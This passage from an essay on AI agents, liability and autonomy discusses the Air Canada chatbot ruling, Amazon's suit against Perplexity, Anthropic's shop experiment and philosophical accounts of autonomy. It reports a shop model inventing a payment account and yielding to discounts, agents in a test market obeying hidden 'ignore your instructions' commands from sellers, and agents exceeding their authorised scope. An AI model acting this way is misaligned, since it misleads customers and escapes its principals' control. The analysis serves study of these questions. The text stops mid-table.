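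The airline's argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a human, since companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers on the job. Comparing the chatbot to an employee did not help the airline, but it does affect where a court looks for fault. With an employee, the court can ask whether the employee was careless. The tribunal instead asked whether the airline had been careless about the chatbot, much as the Singapore court asked what Boonen knew. Under that approach, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for a rare error, although it would have to pay for the same error by a careless employee.

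Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools. The decision also concerned only one refund, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### Whether a user can send an agent to Amazon

The third dispute concerns an agent that did what its user wanted. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Perplexity also chose not to have Comet identify the assistant to Amazon. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it.

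Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. Users had given Perplexity's assistant permission but Amazon had not, so the case seemed to depend on whose permission counted. On 9 March 2026 a district court judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation whatever the users had permitted. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, put the ban on hold later that month.

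At the appeal hearing, the judges were unsure which comparison to use. Judge Eric Tung suggested, according to Stockopedia, that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the court lifted the ban without answering Hinderaker's question. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court reasoned that the assistant could not be the one who accessed Amazon because it is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly either. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions about where to go next, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court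 therefore treated the user as the one who accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

Because the court classed the assistant as a tool, it never had to decide whether a user's permission can replace Amazon's. If the user had given her password to a human shopper, the shopper would have been a second person whose access could be unauthorised.

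Classifying an assistant as only a tool can shift responsibility to its user, because the act then belongs to the user. The sponsor of the Ohio bill on AI personhood wants to stop companies from blaming their software, but in this case the classification helped a software company. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against the users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

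The court's account of who was acting is also open to doubt. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. By that description, two parties guide the assistant, and the user may know nothing about most of the individual steps. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the user could make the same request and receive the same product, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's, and a court might then reach the opposite conclusion. In a brief summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and left it unclear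 when a company is responsible for what its agent does.

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the petition on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

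Amazon then made two moves based on contract law rather than hacking law, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, and it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, on the ground that customers had agreed to conditions of use that exclude unauthorised agents. A spokesperson compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant could use such details without seeing them.

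The amended case against Perplexity is still going on. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the judge suggested at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. For now, a user's permission probably keeps Perplexity from violating the federal computer-access law when the assistant works as the Ninth Circuit described, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the assistant access.

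### A language model in charge of a shop

Experiments can show more directly how well an agent serves its principal. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the results in *Project Vend* (2025). The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt. It chose the products, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers through the office's messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without the model being told, acted as the wholesalers.

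The model found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to order harmful substances. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one, then sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

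Customers also talked the model into discounts. It offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts but was offering them again within days. A human manager who did this for her friends would be disloyal to the owner, but the model had no friends to favour and kept none of the money. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, it treated the customers as people to help in their own right, when its job was to sell to them on the owner's behalf.

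In a second phase, which it reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking customers and stock. It also made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks in which the shop lost money on its sales became rare. Anthropic added a second model as a chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shopkeeper was also willing to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures.

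Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the shopkeeper's limits, so they were harder on it than most customers would be. The experiment also involved only a few shops and had no human shopkeeper for comparison. It can show what kinds of mistakes such an agent makes, but not how often they would occur in an ordinary business.

### Agents on both sides of a market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Arizona State University built a larger test, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In a simulated market, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 acted for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent received a request, searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, and chose and paid for one of their offers. Since the customers were simulated, the researchers knew what each one wanted and how much it was worth to her. They measured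 the agents' success by adding up, over all customers, the value of what each customer received minus the price she paid.

Suppose a meal with everything a customer asked for is worth $30 to her. If her agent buys it for $20, the purchase adds 10 to the total. If the agent buys the same meal elsewhere for $26, the purchase adds only 4, although she still gets what she asked for.

Customers did worse when the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though their agents had more businesses to choose from. The total for GPT-5 fell from about 2,000 to 1,400, for Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 1,700 to 1,350, and for Claude Sonnet 4 from about 1,800 to 600. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, so a longer list did little to help them compare.

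The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. A business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. If a literary agent sold a novel to whichever publisher replied first, the novelist could complain that the agent had not taken reasonable care, even if the agent had nothing to gain by it.

The researchers then let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some claimed false credentials or popularity, and others hid commands in their messages telling the agent to ignore its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were so vulnerable to hidden commands that they sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses. This is worse than a poor bargain, because the agent is in effect taking orders from the other side, and its principal has little control over it if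 anyone who messages it can replace her instructions.

These results come from 2025 models in an artificial market, where customers could not correct their agents or remember a bad restaurant. Newer models may choose better. The design remains useful because it separates completing a purchase from getting the customer a good one, which are easy to confuse in real life.

### Do artefacts follow well-defined rules?

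Johnson and Noorman's argument that people delegate only tasks to artefacts relies on the premise that artefacts follow well-defined rules and vary only in ways that don't matter to people.

B2C2's software fits the first part of this premise because it followed its rules exactly, including the one for an empty exchange. Yet what it did mattered a great deal to the traders, and Boonen had not expected it. Well-defined rules therefore do not guarantee that people know what an artefact will do, because they may not foresee the circumstances in which the rules will apply. Johnson and Noorman could accept this, since the court could still ask the person who wrote the rule why he did so.

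The shop in *Project Vend* is a harder case for Johnson and Noorman, who contrast artefacts that follow well-defined rules with human agents who use discretion. Anthropic told the model to make a profit but left prices and discounts to its judgement. No rule required it to give employees 25 per cent off. A defender of their premise might point out that a language model does follow well-defined rules when it calculates the next piece of text, but no one could work out a pricing policy by reading those rules. The contrast with human discretion depends on rules from which the owner could predict how the shop would treat its customers, and she had none.

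The defender could also treat the model's errors as malfunctions, like a clock whose hands run backwards. This describes the invented payment account well but is less convincing for the discounts. Shopkeepers sometimes have good reason to offer a discount, and Anthropic wanted the model to judge when, so the model was making poor use of latitude it had been given.

The second phase of the experiment gives Johnson and Noorman some support, because the shop did better once the model had to follow a fixed procedure before quoting a price. Their premise may work better as advice than as a description: people should let a program's behavior vary only where they can accept the results. But following this advice strictly would rule out much of what people want from language-model agents, such as planning a holiday.

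If the premise is false of such agents, Johnson and Noorman need another reason for saying that responsibility stays with people. The disputes suggest one that doesn't depend on how much latitude the program had. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot, and Boonen could explain his fallback price to a court.

Using latitude badly is also different from going beyond it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had exceeded what they were authorised to do. Reuters reported that OpenAI had put off releasing a model, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In these cases the agents crossed limits that mattered to the people who had set them. A developer can withhold such a program from use, as OpenAI did, but can't claim compensation from it as a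 novelist can from her literary agent.

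## Autonomy as working without supervision

If the shop owner's purchasing program orders paper while she is asleep, an engineer would call it autonomous, because it works without immediate human control. This is *operational autonomy*, which differs from governing oneself in the moral philosopher's sense. Even among engineers, the word covers three variables: how long a system runs without human input, how wide a choice of means it has, and who sets its goals. A system can have a lot of one and very little of another:

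| | Time without human input | Choice of means | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator thermostat | Years | Motor on or off | The owner |
| B2C2's trading software | Until someone stops it | Any order its pricing rules allow | B2C2 |
| Language-model agent booking a holiday | Minutes or hours | Any flight, hotel or outing it can find and pay for | The user |
| Novelist writing a book | Months | Anything she can put into words | Herself |

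The thermostat runs without supervision for far longer than the language-model agent, but it can only start or stop a motor. Which of them is more autonomous depends on whether we are comparing how long they run or what they can do.

In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) reject the idea that autonomy is a single dimension. They distinguish *self-sufficiency*, the ability to take care of oneself, from *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is fairly self-sufficient, even if its owner decides when and where it cleans. Self-directedness still combines the freedom to choose goals with the freedom to choose means. It helps to separate the two because people often set a program's goal but let it choose the means.

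### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, make everything depend on where goals come from. They define an action as a discrete event that changes the environment, and a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved there. They then define three kinds of thing:

- An *object* has features and can perform actions. A coffee cup is white and can hold liquid.
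- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to somebody else.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one *motivation*, a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

If A is the set of actions a thing can perform, G its set of goals and M its set of motivations, the definitions amount to this:

object: A ≠ ∅

agent: A ≠ ∅ and G ≠ ∅

autonomous agent: A ≠ ∅, G ≠ ∅ and M ≠ ∅

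Every autonomous agent is therefore an agent, and every agent is an object. The same thing can move between the categories. A cup standing on a table with no purpose is only an object, but it becomes your agent when you fill it with coffee, because it then serves your goal of storing the coffee. Luck and d'Inverno also count a rock as an agent while somebody is using it to hammer in tent pegs. Their definition of "agent" covers acting for someone only in a very loose sense, and it includes things that the stricter tests for having a goal exclude.

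They add motivations to avoid an infinite regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, no goal would have an original source, so some agents must generate their own. Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a particular state of the world. Greed, for example, might lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a robot that fits tyres to cars. It has three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals for fitting tyres. When its power is low, it may replace these with the goal of recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing.

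A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe in *Autonomy* describes a simple way to build this. Each motivation has a fixed or variable strength, and the strongest one controls the robot. Suppose achievement has a fixed strength of 5, while hunger starts at 0 and rises by 1 every hour. The robot fits tyres for the first five hours. After that, hunger is stronger, so the robot generates the goal of recharging without anyone telling it to stop work.

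### Placing three machines

A refrigerator's thermostat is an agent by these definitions, since it serves the owner's goal of keeping food cold. It isn't autonomous, because it never generates a goal. Luck and d'Inverno say that ordinary programs similarly serve their programmers' goals but have no motivations from which to generate new ones. B2C2's trading software fits this description, since it followed Boonen's pricing rules and couldn't have adopted another goal, such as protecting B2C2's reputation.

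A language-model agent is harder to classify. If a user asks for two weeks in Bora Bora, the agent may set itself the goal of finding the cheapest week to fly, but only because of what the user wants, which suggests that it isn't autonomous. However, the tyre-fitting robot's motivations also came from other people, since its designers defined "achievement" as fitting tyres. Luck and colleagues accept this, and point out that designers can guide autonomous agents by choosing their motivations.

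It is then unclear why fitting tyres should count as a motivation for the robot when making a profit was only a goal for the model that ran Anthropic's office shop. From the instruction to make a profit, the model generated many other goals, such as finding a supplier of Dutch chocolate milk. Its readiness to give discounts may have come from its training, and certainly didn't come from the owner's instructions. Such a lasting tendency, if it produces goals, is close to what Luck and d'Inverno mean by a motivation.

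Luck and colleagues suggest that the ability to decline a goal is another sign of autonomy. Anyone can use a cup, but a colleague can refuse to help write a paper if helping wouldn't serve her motivations. The model that ran the shop refused to order harmful substances. We could say that it had a motivation that outweighed the customer's request, or that its developer had restricted what the tool would do. The formal definitions don't settle which description is right, because they describe agents with motivations but give no test for whether a system has any.

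These definitions make autonomy all or nothing. Luck and colleagues contrast this with the more common view of autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees. A patient who lets her doctor choose a treatment is less independent than one who chooses for herself, but she is just as autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, since she decided to defer. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation because engineers can measure and adjust it.

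### Levels of autonomy

Most current scales of autonomy measure independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. We can illustrate it with different versions of the purchasing program:

| Level | What the system does | The purchasing program |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as its principal dictates | Sends the orders that the owner types |
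| A.1: restricted | One automated task | Counts the remaining boxes, and she does the rest |
| A.2: partial | Several tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over | Counts boxes and places orders while she watches |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Does the buying, but asks her before changing supplier |
| A.4: high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Does everything unless prices behave strangely, when she steps in |
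| A.5: full | All tasks without oversight | Does everything, whatever happens |

This scale mainly measures how much a human has to be involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the complexity of a system's goals and its effect on the world as separate dimensions, so a simple machine could in principle rank high. Where a thermostat ranks depends on what "all tasks" means. It performs one automated task, which suggests A.1, but that task is its whole job and nobody oversees it, which suggests A.5. The problem is less serious for cars, because engineers broadly know what tasks driving involves. There is no comparable list of tasks for an agent that people use for many kinds of work.

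The scale in Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, is better at capturing the choice of means. It ranks systems by how far a model controls what a program does next:

1. The model's output has no effect on the program's course.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
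4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

The two scales can rate the same program differently. If the purchasing program writes its own code for comparing suppliers but the owner approves every order, it is near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Neither scale measures who set the goal, so a program at the top of both could still be working entirely towards a goal its owner chose. Bradshaw and colleagues are sceptical of such scales in general, and list as a myth the idea that levels of autonomy provide a useful roadmap.

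Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, because the risks grow as people give up control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and its aims reliably match what people want.

### Measuring autonomy

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a *time horizon* for each model it tests. METR estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks and measures how often the model succeeds at them. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person one hour and 50 per cent of those that take five hours, its 80 per cent horizon is one hour and its 50 per cent horizon is five hours.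 These horizons stay the same even if the model finishes the tasks in ten minutes.

METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic also notes that the tests are idealised, because nobody interacts with the model and its mistakes have no real consequences.

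A time horizon shows how demanding a task a model can complete alone, which affects how long someone could sensibly leave it unsupervised. It doesn't directly measure any of the three variables, because METR chooses the goals and the hours are those a person would need, not those the model spends working. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this kind of measurement to gauge how complex a system's goals can be, which they treat separately from autonomy.

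Anthropic's study of how people use agents measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was gradual and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic suspects that factors besides the models contributed, such as users' growing trust and more ambitious projects.

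The length of a turn measures time without human input, though imperfectly. Anthropic sells a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of producing output, it would then take

45 / 2.5 = 18 minutes

although the user would be supervising it no more closely.

Users also changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in, so the drop in approvals alone doesn't show that they stopped supervising. The agent also stopped itself, most often to offer the user a choice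 between approaches, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, while retrieving patients' records averaged 3.2. These ratings come closest to measuring the choice of means, but they are only Claude's impressions of single actions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions. That figure is probably too high, because checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

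None of these figures shows who set the goals. An agent may work alone for 40 minutes on a detailed specification from its user or on only a vague request.

### Alterman's objection to the word "autonomous"

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the design of the product all shape autonomy, so it is not a fixed property of a model. Tollon makes the stronger claim that "autonomous" in the engineering sense does not describe how people design AI systems at all.

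Tollon takes his argument from Alterman's *Rethinking Autonomy*. Researchers usually divide a system's life into a stage when people prepare it and a stage when it runs, and call it autonomous while it runs. But when the system makes an error, they take it back, fix the problem and run it again. Its intelligence depends on both stages, so Alterman gives most of the credit to how people and machines developed it together. Tollon infers that the line between autonomous and non-autonomous stages is spurious. He also thinks we needn't worry about confusing the engineering sense of "autonomy" with the moral one, since the engineering sense doesn't refer to anything.

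Language models go through this cycle on a large scale. A developer trains a model, releases it, studies how people use it and trains it again or builds a successor. Anthropic did something similar with its office shop when it revised the setup for the second phase. Alterman's account fits this history well, and Anthropic's staff deserve much of the credit for the shop's better results.

Running a program is still distinct from preparing it, even when the two alternate in a cycle. Operational autonomy concerns a period of running, so it is compatible with human control before and after that period. While the purchasing program is placing orders at night, nobody is choosing the supplier for it, even if a developer rewrites its instructions the next morning. Similarly, we can say that a ship's captain commanded the ship alone at sea, even though she returns to port for new orders.

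Tollon describes a drone as acting autonomously from the moment it takes off. This fits his view, since he accepts the word in descriptions of a system and objects to it only for the system's design. But engineers who call a system autonomous are often describing how it runs, so he may disagree with them less than he suggests. He also grants in a note that future machines could be autonomous if they set their own goals and updated their own programming, which is a much stricter requirement than running without supervision.

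His argument is stronger when preparation and running overlap. Suppose the purchasing program adjusts its own rules whenever the owner corrects an order. Each correction changes the current order and prepares the program for later ones, so preparation never ends. We could still measure how long the program runs between corrections.

Confusing the two senses can still be harmful. People can draw a false conclusion from a word even if it describes nothing, and "the AI acted autonomously" is a tempting excuse for whoever built or used it.

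### The responsibility gap

Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes harm that seems to deserve blame but there seems to be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow raised this problem for autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon kills enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers didn't tell it to do this, and may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Sparrow argues that we can't hold the weapon responsible either, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

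Tollon objects to Sparrow's remark that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". He imagines a drone that attacks a location a human programmed into it before take-off. The drone carries out the strike by itself, but the people there turn out to be civilians. We wouldn't hold the drone responsible, because the harm was due to human error. The example shows that a machine isn't responsible just because it ran without supervision. It doesn't refute Sparrow's position, because he had a more demanding kind of autonomy in mind.

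The example is easy because the mistake happened before take-off. Suppose instead that an army sends a drone to find and attack enemy vehicles, and it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. No human chose the bus, but the officers may still be at fault if nobody had tested the drone in a place with civilian traffic, just as Air Canada was at fault for taking too little care over its chatbot.

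But if everyone took all reasonable precautions, perhaps no person is to blame. Even then, it doesn't follow that the drone is to blame. If lightning kills someone despite every precaution, the lightning doesn't become guilty just because no person is. To hold the drone responsible, we would have to show that it has whatever makes people responsible, and people are not responsible merely because nobody supervises them.

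Some critics think talk of autonomous agents encourages this mistake. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people attribute to others in social settings, closely tied to holding them accountable, rather than a property a system has more or less of. They warn that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame could then pass from the developers to the models. Their view doesn't fit operational autonomy very well, since whether a turn lasts 45 minutes doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the system. But they have good reason to separate such facts from the question of who should answer for the results.

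In California, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, so some victims may still find that nobody is liable. A Californian airline whose chatbot misled a customer could try to show that it had taken reasonable care, but it couldn't escape liability by saying that the chatbot had acted on its own. Unlike the Ohio bill, AB 316 doesn't address whether AI systems are sentient or could be legal persons.

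### Working alone without experience

Suppose the shop owner employs a human buyer who has a functional duplicate. The duplicate works alone for just as long, considers the same suppliers and stops to ask the owner the same questions. So running without human input and choosing among many means don't require experience.

Whether the duplicate generates goals is less clear, because Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as a desire or preference. They evidently mean a state that generates goals and influences which ones the system pursues, and the duplicate has such states. If desires had to be felt, the duplicate would have none and couldn't be autonomous in their sense. Their tyre-fitting robot couldn't be autonomous either, unless it felt something, and they define its "hunger" only in terms of maintaining its power.

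Having experience doesn't guarantee operational autonomy either. A soldier on parade may feel hot, bored and proud while an officer dictates her every step.

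## Autonomy as governing oneself

Suppose the shop owner instructs her purchasing program to tell a supplier, falsely, that a rival has offered paper at half the price. The program declines and writes that it doesn't deceive people, a principle its developer trained it to follow. If a human buyer refused for that reason, we would say she acted on her own principles, and we might praise her for it. It is less clear whether the program governed itself or only did what its developer made it do.

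### Free choice, reasons and law

In their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Johnson and Noorman describe moral autonomy as something that has traditionally set people apart from everything else. People think, choose and decide before they act, and they act for reasons. Johnson and Noorman place this behaviour "outside the ordinary realm of material causality". In their view, artefacts don't act for reasons, because everything an artefact does is produced by causes.

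Johnson and Noorman also appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". It makes no sense to tell someone she ought to have saved a drowning man if she had no way of reaching him. They extend this to morality as a whole, arguing that there is no point in having moral rules about what a being should do if it can't choose freely what to do.

They find the same idea in Kant, who contrasted things that behave according to natural law with things that behave according to the conception of law. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of that law, but a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road has the rule in mind and stops because of it.

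One can accept both principles without placing people outside the realm of causes. "She can reach him" might mean only that she would reach him if she tried, which is compatible with causes having settled whether she will try. Kant thought morality requires freedom from natural causes, but the contrast as Johnson and Noorman state it concerns only whether a being acts on its idea of a rule. The driver's idea of the rule has causes too, since she learned it from an instructor. If the purchasing program represents a rule against deception and declines because of that rule, it resembles the driver more than the stone. Johnson and Noorman would answer that it still doesn't choose freely.

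### The free-will objection

Johnson and Noorman's answer amounts to an argument that no artefact is morally autonomous, because moral autonomy requires free choice and causes produce whatever an artefact does. They say that this holds whether or not the causes are deterministic, so making a machine less predictable wouldn't make it autonomous. Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the purchasing program might decline in nine runs out of ten and comply in the tenth. But an outcome that depends on a random number is no more up to the program than one that its code fixed in advance.

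Tollon replies that the objection assumes a contested view of free will. He traces this view to Johnson's 2006 paper, in which she finds something mysterious and non-deterministic in human decisions and takes this to make us free. Her view is a form of *libertarianism* about free will, which holds that a choice is free only if earlier events and the laws of nature did not determine it, and that people do make such choices. *Compatibilists* think that a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it. Other philosophers accept the libertarian's requirement for freedom but doubt that anyone meets it. Tollon concludes that if we explain autonomy in Johnson's way, we have to settle whether people have free will before we can say anything about machines.

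A libertarian could accept this and say that her view of machines depends on her view of people, which isn't false just because others dispute it. But the reply does show that pointing out that causes determine what machines do isn't enough. If causes also determine what people do, this doesn't distinguish people from machines. If they don't, the libertarian still has to explain what people have besides randomness, since she doesn't think randomness would make a machine free. Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that philosophers are still trying to work out whether people are free, and how they could be. They decline to discuss whether autonomy could be explained in simpler terms, although their objection depends on the answer.

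### The argument from status

Johnson and Noorman also criticize a way that people come to believe in autonomous machines. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists describe human thought as computation. If human autonomy is a series of computations, a computer could carry out the same series, and some conclude that it would then deserve the same moral status as a person, perhaps including rights. Johnson and Noorman object that the computer would only simulate moral autonomy, and that this reasoning draws a conclusion about moral status from a metaphor.

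Johnson and Noorman also think that counting machines as autonomous would do harm. At present we may treat artefacts merely as means, and people set the limits within which artefacts operate. Neither would hold if machines counted as autonomous. Where many people and devices contribute to an outcome, responsibility might end up "everywhere and nowhere". Johnson and Noorman want people always to remain responsible.

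The complaint about metaphor is a good answer to anyone who infers autonomy from a mere resemblance. But it does not answer a defender of autonomous machines who argues that a machine literally meets the conditions for autonomy. Calling the machine's autonomy a simulation does not settle the question either, because a simulated addition is still an addition, even though a simulated storm is not a storm. We need to know what autonomy is to tell which case it resembles. A program can only imitate autonomy if autonomy means freedom from causes, but if it means responding to reasons in a certain way, a program that responds in that way has it. This part of the argument therefore depends on an account of autonomy, and Tollon disputes the one that Johnson and Noorman supply.

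Their warning about harm doesn't depend on any claim about free will, but it concerns what we should do, not what machines are like. Brey suggests how the two might be connected. He thinks we should judge concepts mainly by their usefulness, and that a useful concept draws attention to important features of a thing without hiding others. By that standard, we shouldn't call today's purchasing program autonomous if the word distracts people from what its developer did. But if some future program did govern itself, refusing to call it autonomous would also hide something important. Some members of a society could govern themselves even if the society found it convenient to deny it.

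We can also hold a machine responsible without excusing anyone. A clerk who steals from a bank is to blame, and so is the manager who never checked the accounts. Johnson and Noorman could reply that companies will use any extra culprit as an excuse, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. That prediction is plausible and supports keeping developers liable even if machines become autonomous.

### Endorsing one's own desires

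Compatibilists hold that an action can have causes and still be self-governed, depending on how it comes about. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) compares several compatibilist accounts and asks whether machines could satisfy them.

On Harry Frankfurt's account, a person governs herself when the desire that moves her to act is one she wants to be moved by. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette. She may also have a second-order desire, a desire about her desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. If she is trying to give up and her craving overcomes her, she doesn't govern herself in lighting the cigarette. Another smoker with an equally strong craving does govern herself if she is content to be a smoker.

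To meet this condition, a machine would need states that lead it to act, an attitude towards those states, and some way for that attitude to affect which of them it acts on. Luck and d'Inverno's tyre-fitting robot doesn't qualify, because it has no preference about which of its motivations it should act on.

The purchasing program is harder to judge. Training could have produced its refusal to deceive people separately from its statement that it doesn't deceive them, so the statement may not show that it endorses honesty. People also learn to recite maxims they don't care about. It would be better evidence if the program noticed that it tended to exaggerate in long negotiations and added a step to check each claim before sending it. Someone who leaves her phone in another room so that she can work does much the same thing.

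The model that ran Anthropic's office shop is the opposite kind of evidence. It announced a plan to end its discounts but was offering them again within days. A person who did this might sincerely want to be firmer and fail, but we can't tell from the announcement alone whether the model wanted to be.

Frankfurt holds that it doesn't matter how someone came to have her desires or to endorse them. On his account, a trained agent can therefore be autonomous if it ends up with the right structure. Critics think this counts too many agents as autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) reports the objection that people can endorse desires that an oppressive upbringing gave them. A woman whose family taught her that women shouldn't have opinions may want to keep quiet and be glad that she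 wants to.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus on the process that leads to an action. It has to respond to reasons and be the agent's own. A process responds to reasons if, in at least some cases, it would have led to a different action had there been good reason for one. A cook washing her hands before preparing food would stop if somebody shouted that the kitchen was on fire. Someone with a severe compulsion to wash might carry on. The two look alike at the sink, and causes explain what both do, but only the cook's behaviour responds to reasons.

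We can test a machine for this by changing the reasons and seeing whether its behaviour changes with them. The method resembles moving the mouse's cheese, but the changes now include moral ones. For the purchasing program, some useful variations would be these:

| Change to the original case | Does it matter morally? | What a responsive program would do |
|---|---|---|
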